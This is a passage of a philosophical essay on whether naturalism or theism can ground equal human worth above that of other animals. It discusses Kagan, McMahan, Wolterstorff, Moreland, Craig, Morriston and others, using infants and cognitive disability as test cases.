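A Kantian who wants to rank humans above other animals might say that rational beings make moral laws together and that other animals take no part in making them. Korsgaard accepts that animals can't help to make these laws but denies that this leaves them unprotected. Similarly, the law protects a tourist from robbery even though she can't vote in the country she is visiting.

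In his 2009 debate with Craig, Kagan made the similarly Kantian suggestion that morality consists of the rules perfectly rational people would agree on. According to *Is God necessary for morality?*, Craig asked what happens if somebody doesn't want to sign the contract. Kagan answered that it binds everyone anyway, however powerful, and would still have bound the Nazis if they had won the war. Since the agreement is hypothetical, actual people can't repeal it.

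In his answer to a reader that July, Craig called this Kagan's "pretended view", on the grounds that Kagan is really a consequentialist, who thinks we should do whatever has the best results. Even if he is, that doesn't show the view is false. Craig also allowed that asking what perfectly rational people would do might be a good way to *find out* our duties, but he did not accept that their agreement could create them.

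Craig's most interesting objection was that Kagan assumes perfectly rational people would agree. If the committee included egoists, or nihilists who think nothing is right or wrong, Craig thought it would fail to agree on any obligations. But an egoist who doesn't know who he will turn out to be has an excellent reason to vote for a rule against murder. A nihilist who doesn't want to be murdered can vote for it too, just as people who don't believe in moral facts can agree on the rules of tennis. After the vote, though, an egoist who finds out he is rich and well guarded may see no reason to keep to the rule. Kagan's view explains fairly well which rules we should have, but not why people must follow them when doing so isn't in their interest.

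A reader asked Craig whether people should be rational even if God didn't exist. Craig replied that he saw no reason to think so on atheism, if "should" means "morally ought". But "should" also seems to have a non-moral meaning. If you know that the match is off whenever it rains, and you see that it is raining, you should conclude that the match is off. Someone who doesn't draw that conclusion has made a mistake, whether or not God commanded him to think clearly.

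Kagan later built on a similar idea in *Answering Moral Skepticism*. According to Cottingham (2024), in *Review of Kagan Answering Moral Skepticism*, Kagan holds that moral facts are facts about *categorical* reasons, which apply to you whatever you want. Kagan thinks there is nothing mysterious about this, because we use the idea of a reason all the time. He can therefore reply to the well-guarded egoist that even someone who doesn't care has a reason not to murder.

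Cottingham thinks Kagan rebuts the sceptics well but never explains what gives these reasons their authority over someone who has no wish to comply. He is surprised that Kagan hardly considers whether God might explain that authority. Kagan could reply, as Wielenberg does about basic ethical facts, that explanation has to stop somewhere.

The existence of categorical reasons doesn't settle how much a human being is worth. If there is a categorical reason not to cause pain, it seems to apply to a rat's pain too. To show that the same pain matters more in a person, Kagan needs his separate claim that persons, and beings who could have been persons, have a higher moral status.

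## Infants, cognitive disability and equal worth

A newborn isn't yet rational or self-conscious, so it isn't yet a person in Kagan's sense, and some human beings never become one. If people are worth more than rats because of what they can do, it is hard to see why these human beings should have the same worth as everyone else. Theists have used this difficulty to argue against naturalism.

### The argument

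1. If naturalism is true, human beings can have greater worth than other animals only because of capacities such as reason.
2. Some human beings lack these capacities, or have less of them than some animals do.
3. The human beings who have these capacities have them to different degrees.
4. So if naturalism is true, some human beings are worth no more than some animals, and human beings are not equal in worth.
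5. But all human beings have equal worth, and all have greater worth than any other animal.
6. Therefore, naturalism is false.

The second half of line 4 also assumes that having more of a capacity brings more worth. McMahan (2008), in *Challenges to Human Equality*, distinguishes two problems. The *separation problem* is to find a morally important difference between all human beings and all other animals. The *equality problem* is to explain how human beings can be equal despite their unequal abilities. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, finds the equality problem more troubling.

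Four cases help test the replies. Nora is a healthy newborn. Daniel is forty and has had a profound cognitive disability since birth. He loves music and recognizes his sister's voice, but he can't use language or make plans. The third case is a chimpanzee who can solve problems Daniel can't. The fourth, adapted from Arneson, is an alien who looks like green slime and reasons as well as any of us. Most people would say Nora, Daniel and the alien matter as much as you do, and the chimpanzee matters less.

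Some critics find comparisons between disabled people and animals offensive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*. Philosophers who make these comparisons often point to medical research. Scientists do painful and sometimes lethal experiments on primates to benefit human health, but they may not enrol someone with a cognitive disability like Daniel's in a study unless he is likely to benefit and the risk is negligible.

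The American philosopher Eva Feder Kittay doubts that we can be certain that any human being has only the mental capacities of an animal. McMahan replies that because the brain develops gradually, its development has very likely stopped in some people before they acquired the relevant capacities. Even if he is right, it is very hard to tell who these people are. Relatives and carers often report that the longer they spend with someone who at first seemed unresponsive, the more they notice about what he wants and feels. So line 2 is safer as a claim about newborns than about any particular disabled adult, and Daniel's limitations are stipulated.

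### Wolterstorff and Moreland

The Christian philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff criticised secular accounts of human worth in his book *Justice: Rights and Wrongs* (2008) and summarised the criticism in a lecture, *Can Human Rights Survive Secularization?* (2009). He looks for a feature that all human beings and no other animals have, and that gives each human being more worth than any other animal.

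Wolterstorff starts with the capacity to act for reasons. Some of the higher mammals seem to have it, so he raises the standard to the capacity to form, follow and revise a plan for one's life. That excludes chimpanzees, but also people with advanced Alzheimer's disease. He therefore includes anyone who has the capacity or once had it. Nora still doesn't qualify, so he adds anyone who will have it if they mature. To include Daniel, he has to loosen the requirement again, to belonging to a species whose properly formed members have the capacity when they mature.

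Now every human being qualifies and no other animal does. But Wolterstorff thinks this last property is too unimpressive to give anyone much worth. A chimpanzee who can actually act for a reason has something better. Wolterstorff compares the problem to a seesaw and argues that it defeats every account based on capacities.

Wolterstorff does think that Kantian accounts work for people who have the capacity for rational action. He also doesn't press the equality problem. In *Secular accounts* (The Immanent Frame, 2009), he says that differences of degree don't matter for human rights as long as everyone has a certain minimum of worth. He was replying to Simone Chambers, who had complained in *Do good philosophers make good citizens?* (The Immanent Frame, 2009) that his book treats secular philosophy, especially Kantianism, too briefly.

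Moreland does raise the problem of equality. In *Human Persons and Equal Rights*, published in Scriptorium Daily, he recalls that his daughter Ashley brought home a flier about Martin Luther King that said all human beings should have equal rights. He asked her to pretend there was no God and pointed out that people differ in looks, brains and usefulness. Ashley answered that everyone has a belly button. Moreland asked whether people with large ones should have more rights, and whether we could use someone who had lost his as a doorstop. He concluded that equal rights need an important basis that everyone shares equally, and he thinks the image of God provides one.

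Wolterstorff doesn't go as far as line 6. He says that the lack of an adequate secular account today doesn't show that there will never be one, and that people can affirm everyone's dignity without being able to explain it. But he worries that a society that can't explain this dignity might stop respecting it. His argument therefore gives naturalists something to explain, but it doesn't show that their view is false.

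### Giving up line 5

Singer and McMahan accept much of line 4 and reject line 5. Under Singer's principle, Daniel's pain counts as much as an equal pain of yours, but so does the chimpanzee's.

McMahan, a moral individualist like Rachels, thinks nobody can solve the separation problem. In McMahan (2005), *Our Fellow Creatures*, he explains that if it is permissible to kill an animal to save several people's lives, his view implies that it is also permissible to kill a human being for that purpose, provided that he has no morally important characteristic that the animal lacks and nobody has a special relationship with him. McMahan admits that his conclusions and Rachels's tend to be "abhorrent to all right-thinking people". But he allows that relationships can give people further reasons, so Daniel's sister may owe him much more than she owes any chimpanzee.

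McMahan would mostly close the gap by treating animals better, but he sees a limit to this. Some infants are born without the higher parts of the brain and are never conscious. McMahan argues that if it is seriously wrong to kill such an infant, it must also be seriously wrong to kill an animal that can't be conscious, which he finds unacceptable.

Nora's case raises a further difficulty for common opinion. *Infanticide* (McMahan, 2007) points out that a premature baby doesn't differ intrinsically from a foetus that could survive outside the womb. People who think a late abortion can be permissible for an important enough reason therefore find it hard to explain why killing a premature baby could never be permissible.

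Other philosophers think that we should trust line 5 more than any argument against it. They follow the English philosopher G. E. Moore, who was more certain that he had hands than of any sceptic's premises. A naturalist could say the same and reject line 1, even without knowing what else gives humans their worth. But evolution gives the naturalist some reason to distrust a strong feeling that our own species matters most. The naturalist would be safer relying on the narrower conviction that nobody may experiment on Daniel, which could be true even if nobody may experiment on the chimpanzee.

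### Five naturalist replies

Naturalists who want to keep line 5 need a better account of what gives human beings their worth. The table shows whether each proposal gives the four the same moral status as an ordinary adult.

| Source of full moral status | Nora | Daniel | Chimpanzee | Alien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being rational, or having the potential to be | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Belonging to a species whose normal members are rational | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
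| Being a person, or having been able to be one | Disputed | In part | No | Yes |
| Being rational, or being someone's child | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Having enough of some ability | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold | Yes |

**Potential.** Nora will be able to reason if she grows up. The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that having the potential to acquire a status doesn't give you the rights that go with it. A potential president of the United States, for example, has no right to command the army. Defenders of the argument answer that we already treat people differently because of their potential, as when we give music scholarships to promising children.

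But a scholarship helps a child who will later be a musician. McMahan accepts that we should consider how our actions will affect Nora when she is older, but he asks why we should judge a killing by the respect due to a nature that the victim doesn't yet have, and will have only if nobody kills her. A natural answer is that killing her takes that future away, which is an excellent reason not to kill her. But this reason concerns how much she has to lose, and someone with more to lose needn't have a higher status.

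Tooley tested the importance of potential by imagining a chemical that would enable a kitten to develop into a rational being. McMahan's updated version uses gene therapy, which a scientist can still reverse for a moment afterwards. McMahan thinks she would have no more reason to leave the therapy in place than she had to give it. If so, the potential gives the kitten no new status. Someone who already thinks the treated kitten is like Nora will disagree. Either way, the appeal to potential can't support Daniel's claim to equal worth, because he can't become rational with any help now available.

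Carl Cohen, who defends medical research on animals, says that disability doesn't exclude anyone from the moral community, because "the issue is one of kind". Daniel belongs to a species whose normal members can reason, and the chimpanzee doesn't. A disabled member of the alien's species would have the same protection, so this view isn't biased towards human beings.

It is hard to explain how other people's abilities can give Daniel a higher status. McMahan uses the doctrine of original sin to illustrate this difficulty. Suppose human beings are born sinful and deserve hell unless Jesus saves them. Suppose also that God creates one woman without this sin, and she has never heard of Jesus. If we should treat individuals according to what is normal for their kind, she deserves hell too. Most people would expect a just God to judge her by what she herself is like.

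McMahan also imagines gene therapy that makes some chimpanzees rational. If these Superchimps came to outnumber the others, rationality would become normal for chimpanzees. The ordinary ones would then gain higher status without changing. Defenders can reply that a norm isn't an average, and that human beings would still be rational by nature even if most of them lost their reason. Foot's account of natural goodness might explain how. But it would explain only why Daniel's condition is a defect, and a defect isn't obviously a source of worth.

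Kagan's view, modal personism, gives a higher status to those who could have been persons. Daniel could have been one if his brain had developed normally, whereas the chimpanzee never could. But this gives Daniel only a somewhat higher status than an animal with similar abilities. Kagan allows that an animal with much greater abilities might still matter more, so the chimpanzee could matter more than Daniel.

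The philosopher DeGrazia compares a modal person to a kicker who misses a field goal in American football. The kicker might have made it, but he gets no points for that. DeGrazia also considers two impaired infants, only one of whom might have been a person, and doubts that this makes a difference to their status. Kagan would be inclined to deny the higher status to someone who lacked the genes for a normal brain and could not have existed with different genes, so how much Daniel counts would depend on the cause of his disability.

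McMahan points out in *On 'Modal Personism'* that Kagan's definition covers those who could have been persons but no longer can be. It therefore leaves out healthy newborns like Nora, who can still become persons. An infant born without the higher brain might then have a higher status than Nora, which McMahan finds impossible to believe. Kagan mentions that he could widen the definition. But if being closer to personhood also raises status, as he suggests, a late foetus might then count for more than Daniel. And if gene therapy could one day turn a dog into a person, the wider definition might include dogs too.

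Kittay bases human worth on relationships of care rather than on abilities. On one version of her view, being someone's child is enough for full moral status. She also emphasises that human beings share a form of life, including hopes, fears and ways of knowing one another. This fits how we treat Daniel, whose sister values him without first testing his reasoning.

McMahan replies that if sharing a life with people is what counts, some dogs meet that standard better than some human beings. He quotes the philosopher George Pitcher, who wrote that he and his partner loved their two dogs as "surrogate children". Being someone's child is a better criterion in one way, because Daniel would still be someone's child if his whole family died or abandoned him. But the chimpanzee is also someone's child. Kittay would have to explain why having a human mother matters more than having a chimpanzee mother,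 without appealing to human abilities.

Relationships also seem to give reasons only to those in them, whereas full moral status should give every moral agent a reason to protect Nora. Her father has a special reason to feed her, but the green alien isn't related to her. If her status depended on her ties to other human beings, the alien might still treat her better than a puppy out of respect for her father, but it would have no reason to do so *for her own sake*.

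In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American political philosopher John Rawls proposed a way to reconcile equality with differences in ability. He based equality on moral personality, meaning the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of what is good. In his view, everyone who has enough of this capacity has the same basic rights, even if some people have more of it than others. Rawls called this kind of basis for equality a *range property* and compared it to being inside a circle, where some points are nearer to the centre than others but all are equally inside.

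Arneson objects that Rawls never says how much is enough or why having more makes no difference. He has a similar worry about Kantian accounts of rational agency, which he compares to a theory on which height determines moral status and everyone over six feet tall is a first-class citizen. If being taller is better, it seems odd that someone seven feet tall should have no advantage over someone six feet one. A vague boundary helps with people close to six feet tall, but it doesn't explain why height stops mattering above it.

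Some thresholds have an explanation. Once you pass your driving test, you have as much right to drive as a racing champion, because the test is meant to show that you are safe enough. Likewise, a defender of equality could say that rights protect people's control over their own lives, and that a modest ability to plan is enough to give someone a life to control. This seems a promising answer for ordinary adults.

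It doesn't settle the other cases. As McMahan points out, a threshold low enough to include very young children will probably include chimpanzees, and one high enough to exclude all animals will exclude those children too. Rawls avoided part of this problem by counting the potential for moral personality, which includes Nora but not Daniel. McMahan also finds it hard to believe that a child becomes everyone's equal at some moment in a process as gradual as growing up.

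A feature that doesn't come in degrees would avoid the need for a threshold. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested that persons, unlike other animals, have desires about which of their own desires should move them to act, as when a smoker wants her wish to quit to win out. In reply, Arneson imagines two kinds of deer that differ only in that one kind, when in heat, briefly wants its desire to graze to go away. This passing wish wouldn't make those deer persons. The feature may be all-or-nothing, but it doesn't seem important enough to explain a large difference in worth.

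### Whether theism does better

The argument from infants and disability supports theism only if theists can explain the worth of Nora and Daniel. Craig holds that human beings resemble God by being persons. But Daniel and, for now, Nora fall short of the self-consciousness, rationality and free will that Craig used to distinguish people from chimpanzees. Craig called these attributes sufficient, not necessary, so he can say that Nora and Daniel are persons in some other way, but he would then have to explain how.

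Wolterstorff argues against his fellow theists that if the image of God consists in capacities, or in a role that requires them, such as ruling over other creatures, then some human beings don't bear it. Most Christian theologians would reject that conclusion.

Moreland answers that every human being is a person. He compares being human to being red, and being a person to being coloured. Nothing can be red without being coloured, and nobody can be human without being a person, though some coloured things aren't red and some persons, such as angels, aren't human. He thinks a human being is a *substance*, a unified thing that stays the same through change and has a nature that makes it the kind of thing it is. On this view, Nora and Daniel both have a rational nature, though she doesn't express it yet and he never will.

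This gives the verdicts most people want in all four cases, but Wolterstorff doubts that having such a nature is enough for dignity. He imagines a superbly designed car that no mechanic can get to run, and says he would rather have a working Ford than a BMW like that. Similarly, he thinks a higher animal's actual ability to act for a reason is worth more than an unexpressed rational nature. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since we value cars mostly for driving us around, but it raises the right question of why a nature should matter so much in someone who will never have the abilities that make it matter.

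Moreland thinks naturalists can't adopt his answer even if it works. He argues that science has tended to do away with substances, as when physicists stopped treating heat as a fluid and explained it by the motion of particles. He also quotes the biologist Ernst Mayr and the philosopher David Hull, who held that evolving species don't have the fixed natures that older philosophers attributed to them. But Hull conceded that these consequences don't strictly follow from Darwin's theory. Wolterstorff offers the appeal to human nature as a possible *secular* account for anyone who believes in human nature, "whatever one's ontology of the matter", so an Aristotelian naturalist could accept it.

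The philosopher Rahul Kumar has defended a view close to this, that what we owe a living thing depends partly on the life cycle characteristic of its species. McMahan considers a version on which every human being has an inner tendency towards reason, and asks where in Daniel a naturalist could find it. The likeliest place is his genes. If his genes are normal but something has blocked them, he might once have had the tendency, but he would have lost it early in life, because genes that direct a brain's growth can't rebuild it afterwards. If the genes are defective or missing, he may never have had it. It is hard to believe that Daniel's worth depends on which of these happened.

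Moreland can avoid this objection because he locates a person's nature in the soul, and a missing gene needn't change what kind of soul Daniel has. This is an advantage over the naturalist's version. But Moreland believes that chimpanzees have souls too, so he needs a reason to think that Daniel's is rational and the chimpanzee's isn't. He can't appeal to their abilities, because the chimpanzee can do more. He could say that rational souls come with human bodies, but that comes close to assuming what he set out to show. And even if Daniel has a rational soul, Wolterstorff's question about unexpressed natures remains. For this reason, Wolterstorff grounds human worth in God's love for every human being rather than in capacities or human nature.

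## God as the ground of special value

Wolterstorff turned to God's love because he thought neither human abilities nor human nature could give everyone equal worth. Craig instead starts with a theory of what goodness is, which has implications for human beings only when combined with another claim.

### God as the standard of goodness

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Philosophers now ask a similar question about God's will. If God wills kindness because it is good, its goodness doesn't depend on God. If kindness is good because God wills it, then cruelty would have been good if God had willed it instead. In the Reasonable Faith podcast episode *The Euthyphro Dilemma Once Again*, Craig attributes a version of the second view to the medieval philosopher William of Ockham and rejects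 it.

Craig gives a third answer, that God wills kindness because God himself is good. God is by nature loving, generous and fair, and this nature is the standard of goodness, so he couldn't have willed that we hate one another. His commands express his nature and create our duties. In Reasonable Faith's *The Euthyphro Dilemma Once More*, Craig allows that God has reasons for his commands. For example, God forbids the rape of children because it is unjust and injures them. But Craig thinks any explanation of why it is wrong to injure the innocent must eventually stop at God's character.

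This theory makes God more valuable than everything else, but that doesn't yet make a human being more valuable than a rat. Devin, a volunteer for Craig's ministry, overlooked this gap in an argument he sent to Craig in 2012. He argued that without God everything in the universe is the same kind of stuff, so it would be irrational to value people more than rocks. If God exists, there is something greater than everything else, which Devin thought gives us a basis for valuing some things more than others. In Reasonable Faith's *The Plausibility of Grounding Moral Values in God* (2012), Craig agreed with almost everything Devin said. But the existence of a being greater than both people and rocks doesn't by itself make people greater than rocks, just as a mountain doesn't make one of two nearby hills taller than the other.

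Craig cannot explain human worth by the same likeness to God that he uses to explain goodness. On his theory, God is the standard of goodness, and people are good when their character is like God's. A cruel prison guard lacks that likeness, so if his worth depended on it, he would be worth less than a kind nurse, and perhaps less than an affectionate dog. But the guard is supposed to have the same dignity as the nurse. Craig therefore needs some other likeness to God to explain human worth, and a separate reason to think that it matters.

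God's commands don't explain why people would be worth more than other animals either. God could forbid us to kill people and allow us to kill rats, but a command to protect something doesn't give it worth. A park keeper can keep visitors off one lawn and let them picnic on an identical one without making the first lawn more valuable. If a just God protects people more strictly than rats, it is presumably because people already matter more.

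### Whether love and justice need God

In *Must There Be a Standard of Moral Goodness Apart from God?*, Morriston (2001) asks whether God is good because he is loving and just, or whether love and justice are good because God has them. If God is good because he is loving and just, then love and justice are the real standard, and would be even if God didn't exist. Morriston makes an exception for theists who think that God and his nature are the same thing, but he can't see how that could be true.

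Craig says that love and justice are good because God has them. He defended this view on the podcast against the philosopher Jeremy Koons, who had raised much the same objection. Craig thinks we can say what God's goodness consists of (love, mercy and so on) even if we can't explain why those qualities are good beyond the fact that God has them.

To illustrate this, Craig borrows a comparison from the philosopher William Alston. People once defined a metre as the length of a particular metal bar in Paris. The bar was itself the standard, so it didn't have to match anything else to be a metre long. Craig adds that a recording has high fidelity if it sounds like the live orchestra, but the orchestra doesn't have to sound like anything else.

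Morriston points out that any other bar of the same length would have served just as well as the standard metre, whereas Alston and Craig don't think anyone else could have taken God's place. If they say that God is special because only he is perfectly loving and just, then love and justice are again the standard of goodness. Morriston also argues, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, that the bar only helped people pick out a certain length. If somebody had melted it down, a metre-long table would still have been a metre long. In the same way, God might help believers pick out what goodness is, and love and justice could be good without him.

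Büttner and Dolby (2025) make a related point in *A Critique of the Neo-Platonist Theory of Moral Value*. We know what would count as a griffin, although none has ever existed. We could likewise judge whether a nurse is loving in the way the Bible describes God as loving, even if the description were fiction. Craig can answer that his theory is about what goodness is, not about how we apply the word "good". This is fair, since being able to recognise a loving nurse without God doesn't prove that her love would be good without God, but he still has to give a reason for thinking it wouldn't be.

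Craig's comparison with music doesn't give a reason to think that goodness depends on God. A recording of a computer-generated symphony that no orchestra has ever played can be beautiful, even though it isn't faithful to any performance. Similarly, a mother's love for her child could be good without God if goodness is like beauty, but not if it is like fidelity. Morriston finds it very counterintuitive that nobody could be morally good or bad without God, though he admits that people's intuitions differ.

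Craig's other reply is that explanation has to stop somewhere and that God is the least arbitrary place to stop. In his answer to Devin, he called human beings a "premature and implausible stopping point". Craig thinks that God is the greatest conceivable being and therefore morally perfect, and that "it makes no sense to ask why the paradigm of goodness is good".

Büttner and Dolby argue that this is circular. Craig chooses God as the standard because God is morally perfect, but if God is what makes anything good, his moral perfection can't be a reason for choosing him. It would be like choosing the Paris bar as the standard metre because it was already a metre long. Craig could avoid the circularity by using Adams's comparison between goodness and water, since people could recognise both before they knew what they were. But what they recognise in God is his love and justice, and Morriston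 asks why we need any standard beyond these. He calls the further claim that they are good only because God has them "theological window-dressing". He adds that Craig's theory gives God no more control over goodness than its rivals do, because God didn't choose his own nature.

### Smith's objection

Craig rejected Wielenberg's theory partly because it includes abstract objects. In *Craig, Anti-Platonism, and Objective Morality*, Smith (2017) argues that Craig's opposition to them undermines his own ethics. According to Smith, Craig's view can't account for the qualities of moral virtues or even of human beings, and it loses the connection between morality and people. Smith thinks Christian ethics would benefit from a Platonic view, on which such qualities really exist.

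The objection matters here because Craig bases human worth on a likeness between people and God. If both are persons, it is natural to think that they share something, namely personhood. Craig could reply that two things can be alike without sharing some third thing, just as two ripe tomatoes match in colour whether or not redness exists as an abstract object.

That seems a good reply, but it also helps Wielenberg. If God can be just without an abstract object called justice, an act can be wrong without one called wrongness. Wielenberg could then drop the abstract objects and keep his claim that cruelty makes acts wrong, and Craig could no longer object that a physical situation can't "reach out" to abstract objects.

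### Likeness to God

According to Genesis, God created human beings in his image. Craig discusses this idea in *In Quest of the Historical Adam* (2021) and in an earlier class, Reasonable Faith's *Doctrine of Man (Part 4)* (2020), where he takes the image to be a real likeness between human beings and God. He says human beings are finite, like the rest of creation, but are the only created things that are persons, as God is. Part of his evidence is that Genesis later describes Adam's son Seth as being in Adam's image, and Seth was a human being like his father, not his deputy or representative.

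Craig also says that human beings kept the image of God when they fell into sin, because Genesis 9:6 still ascribes it to them. So the cruel guard has it too. Newborns are a less obvious case. In an email that Craig's interviewer quotes in Patheos' *In Quest of the Historical Adam*, the biblical scholar Mike Heiser asked whether Craig thinks newborns exercise reason and free choice. Heiser thought the image was a status God confers, and that God gives people their abilities so they can live up to it.

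Craig answered that even a newly fertilised egg has a rational soul and is therefore a person. He called it a person "with potential" rather than a potential person. Nora, the newborn in the last section's examples, and Daniel, the man with a profound cognitive disability, would then be as much like God as anyone else. Craig's answer is essentially Moreland's, but basing worth on *likeness* raises a further difficulty. A chimpanzee that can work out how to reach a banana seems at least as much like a rational God as a soul that will never have a thought. Craig could say that Daniel's soul will think after death, but then its likeness to God would lie mostly in the future.

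Linville also bases human worth on our being persons, as God is, but he argues from human dignity to God. He begins by attacking rival ethical theories. According to Moral Apologetics' *Mark Linville's Argument from Personal Dignity, Part II*, he thinks that egoism and utilitarianism can't give individuals moral standing, and he also criticises virtue theory. A utilitarian who cares only about total happiness has no objection in principle to making one man miserable if enough other people enjoy it.

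Linville concludes that persons have a worth that doesn't depend on their usefulness or anything else outside them. Moral Apologetics' *Mark Linville’s Argument from Personal Dignity, Part III* explains that, for him, this worth is the reason for Christ's command to love people unconditionally. He considers it intrinsic but derivative, because human persons get it by resembling a God who is himself a person. Moral Apologetics' *Summary of Chapter 4 of God and Morality* quotes a later chapter in which Linville describes God as "both metaphysically and axiologically ultimate", meaning that nothing is more basic than God in existence or value.

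An attractive feature of Linville's view is that the most valuable being has always been a person. If naturalism is true, there were no persons for billions of years, and it can seem strange that they should matter so much once they appeared.

But resembling something valuable doesn't always make a thing valuable. A man with the same shoe size as Mozart isn't a better musician for it, though a man with the same ear for harmony might be. So Linville has to say whether being a person is part of what makes God valuable. If it is, being a person seems to be valuable in itself, and a girl who can think and love would have this value even if there were no God. If it isn't, resembling God in this way may matter no more than having Mozart's shoe size. Morriston raises the same question about love and justice.

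Linville could reply that persons can't exist without God. If he is right, the girl wouldn't exist in a godless world. But that claim is about what persons need in order to exist, and it doesn't show that their worth comes from resembling God.

### A role that God assigns

Richard Middleton, whose book *The Liberating Image* Craig discusses at length, thinks that human beings are God's image because God appointed them to rule the earth on his behalf. He compares Genesis with Egyptian texts that call the pharaoh the image of a god. Craig accepts that God gave human beings this task but denies that the image consists in it. He thinks that the Egyptian texts describe a god living in the pharaoh's body, and that ancient Jews, whose religion forbade images of God, would have recoiled from this idea.

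Craig mainly objects that we can't tell what a thing is from its purpose. In *God’s Image* (2023), he gives the example of a car. Its essential purpose is to transport people, but a horse-drawn carriage has that purpose too. In the Patheos interview he added that nobody can have a status without the right properties, giving heirs and royalty as examples.

Those examples don't help him exclude people who can't rule. Henry VI inherited the throne of England from his father before he was nine months old, and other people governed for him. Ballard (2024), in *Incarnational Human Dignity*, makes the general point that someone can hold an office without being able to perform its duties. So even if Wolterstorff is right that ruling takes abilities that Nora and Daniel lack, they could still share in the office.

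It is harder to see why the office would make people worth more. A head teacher has authority over her pupils, but that gives firefighters no reason to rescue her before them. If God put people in charge of animals as a farmer puts a shepherd in charge of sheep, the obvious result is that people have to look after the animals. Ballard replies that receiving such an office from God is a great honour. Wolterstorff's account of God's love also depends on the idea that an honour can increase someone's worth.

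### God's love

Redmond (2017), in *Against Wolterstorff’s Theistic Attempt to Ground Human Rights*, explains that Wolterstorff distinguishes several kinds of love. When you love something because it attracts you, you respond to a worth it already has. When you love someone by wishing them well, you may improve their life, for instance by feeding them, but the love itself doesn't improve it. Wolterstorff therefore proposed a third kind, attachment. For example, a boy named Nathan has bonded with an ugly stuffed animal, though he knows that other toys are nicer.

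In his 2008 book, Wolterstorff suggested that God loves every human being in this way, equally and permanently, and that this love gives them their worth. According to First Things' *Righting Wrongs and Wronging Rights*, the philosopher Paul Weithman compared this to *The Velveteen Rabbit*, a children's story in which a boy's love makes his toy rabbit real. The Vatican made a similar claim in its 2024 declaration *Dignitas Infinita*. As quoted by ICLRS, an American centre for the study of law and religion, the declaration says that God confers "an infinite dignity" on all men and women by loving them infinitely.

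But if you burn Nathan's toy, you wrong Nathan, not the toy. Redmond reports that Wolterstorff now accepts this objection and concedes that God's attachment to human beings could explain why harming them wrongs God, but not why it wrongs them.

Wolterstorff replaced attachment with the desire for friendship. He imagines a good and much-loved king who is lonely and chooses a few of his subjects as friends. A neighbour who sneers "Big deal!" at one of them wrongs that person in a way that wasn't possible before. Wolterstorff infers that the king's choice gave the new friends additional worth, though he admits this is somewhat mysterious. On his account, God wants to be friends with every human being, so every human being has the worth that comes with this honour.

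Redmond doubts the inference. If James and his neighbour wrongly believe that the king chose James as a friend, the neighbour's sneer seems to wrong James just as much, although he has received no honour. The neighbour would also wrong James by saying "Big deal!" if he won a car, but nobody thinks that winning a car would increase his worth. In each case James already matters, and the neighbour shows contempt for something good in his life. God's friendship might still give people worth, but Wolterstorff's story no longer gives us a reason to think so.

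If love did give people worth, human love might do it too. Daniel's sister loves him, so her love would give him some worth. But some people have nobody who loves them, whereas God could love everyone, always and equally, which is an advantage of theism. However, a perfectly good God presumably loves rats as well, so Wolterstorff has to explain why God's love for human beings is different.

Wolterstorff answers that a rational God wants friendship only with creatures that could return it, which crocodiles can't. Daniel may not be able to either, but God can give him the ability in the afterlife. Wollen, in *Does God Ground Human Rights?*, asks why God couldn't do the same for an ape he names Chunky by gradually improving her brain. Wolterstorff could reply that being a person belongs to human nature and not to the nature of an ape. He admires human nature but doesn't think it alone explains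 why a severely impaired person has dignity. He can consistently say, though, that it makes people *eligible* for an honour, as citizenship makes someone eligible for a national medal. Even so, if Chunky would still be Chunky after the change, God has the same reason to want her friendship as he has to want Daniel's.

Wolterstorff doesn't try to prove that God loves everyone. He calls his argument "hypothetical", in a passage that *Wolterstorff on Rights Grounded in Respect of Worth 3.2.7* (2009) quotes with some surprise. The lack of proof wouldn't be a problem for Craig, who only needs to show that human beings would have special worth *if* God existed.

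### The Euthyphro question about human worth

Does God value human beings because they are valuable, or are they valuable because God values them? Craig's third answer appeals to God's nature, but that doesn't help here. A loving nature may explain why God loves his creatures, but not why he values people more than rats. Explaining that requires some difference between people and rats.

If the difference is that people can reason, love and choose, naturalists can point to it too, and God recognises human worth without creating it. Theists can avoid this result by choosing a difference that exists only if naturalism is false, such as an immaterial soul. Ballard suggests another difference, that every human being could become morally excellent after death, when God will heal any impairment that prevents it. Naturalists can't say this about Daniel. But it is mainly a reason to think that Daniel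 has a great deal to gain, and having more to gain doesn't necessarily make someone matter more.

Suppose instead that people are valuable only because God values them. Then it seems that he could have valued rats more, and that if he had, rats would have been entitled to experiment on us. The philosopher Jordan Wessling develops this worry into a dilemma for Wolterstorff, which Wollen explains:

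1. Either God must offer his friendship to every human being, or he could have withheld it from some of them.
2. If he must offer it, something about human beings must require him to. But then that feature seems enough to explain their dignity, and the offer adds nothing.
3. If he could have withheld it, he might have withheld it from newborns or from people with Alzheimer's disease, and they would have had no dignity.

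A theist could accept the third line and trust that God would never do such a thing. But the natural explanation of why he wouldn't is that it would be unfair to the newborns, which suggests that they already matter.

Ballard denies that an arbitrary choice is a problem. He bases dignity on the incarnation, the Christian doctrine that God became a human being in Jesus. If Lincoln's pen broke as he was about to sign the Emancipation Proclamation and he borrowed yours, you would be honoured, even if he picked it at random from several he was offered. In the same way, Ballard argues, God honoured everyone with a human nature by using that nature to save the world. God didn't have to find human beings valuable first, just as you might rescue a battered desk from the roadside because you could make it beautiful.

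Ballard thinks God had a reason to live a sinless human life rather than a sinless rabbit life, because only human beings are guilty of sin.

His example shows that an honour can be arbitrary. But if you and another adviser fell into the Potomac the next day, you wouldn't deserve the only lifebelt because Lincoln had used your pen. You would have a wonderful story, which is something good in your life, like James's car. Ballard's account also leaves out the intelligent green alien from the last section, who doesn't have a human nature. He could say that the alien has dignity for some other reason, since he thinks dignity may have several sources, but that reason might then be enough for human beings too.

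The most promising answer may be that human worth depends on both God and human features, as the legality of a chess move depends on both the rules and the position. People would matter more than rats because they can reason and love, but those abilities would count only because God exists. This avoids making God's choice arbitrary, but the theist then has to explain what God adds. If a girl would think, love and scream when burned in exactly the same way whether or not God existed, it is hard to see why she would matter only if God existed.

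### The requirements again

Each theistic account has to meet the same four requirements as the naturalist ones.

| Source of worth | Greater than other animals' | Equal | Permanent | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness to God through a rational soul | Yes, if other animals lack such souls | Yes, if every such soul is equally like God | Yes | Yes |
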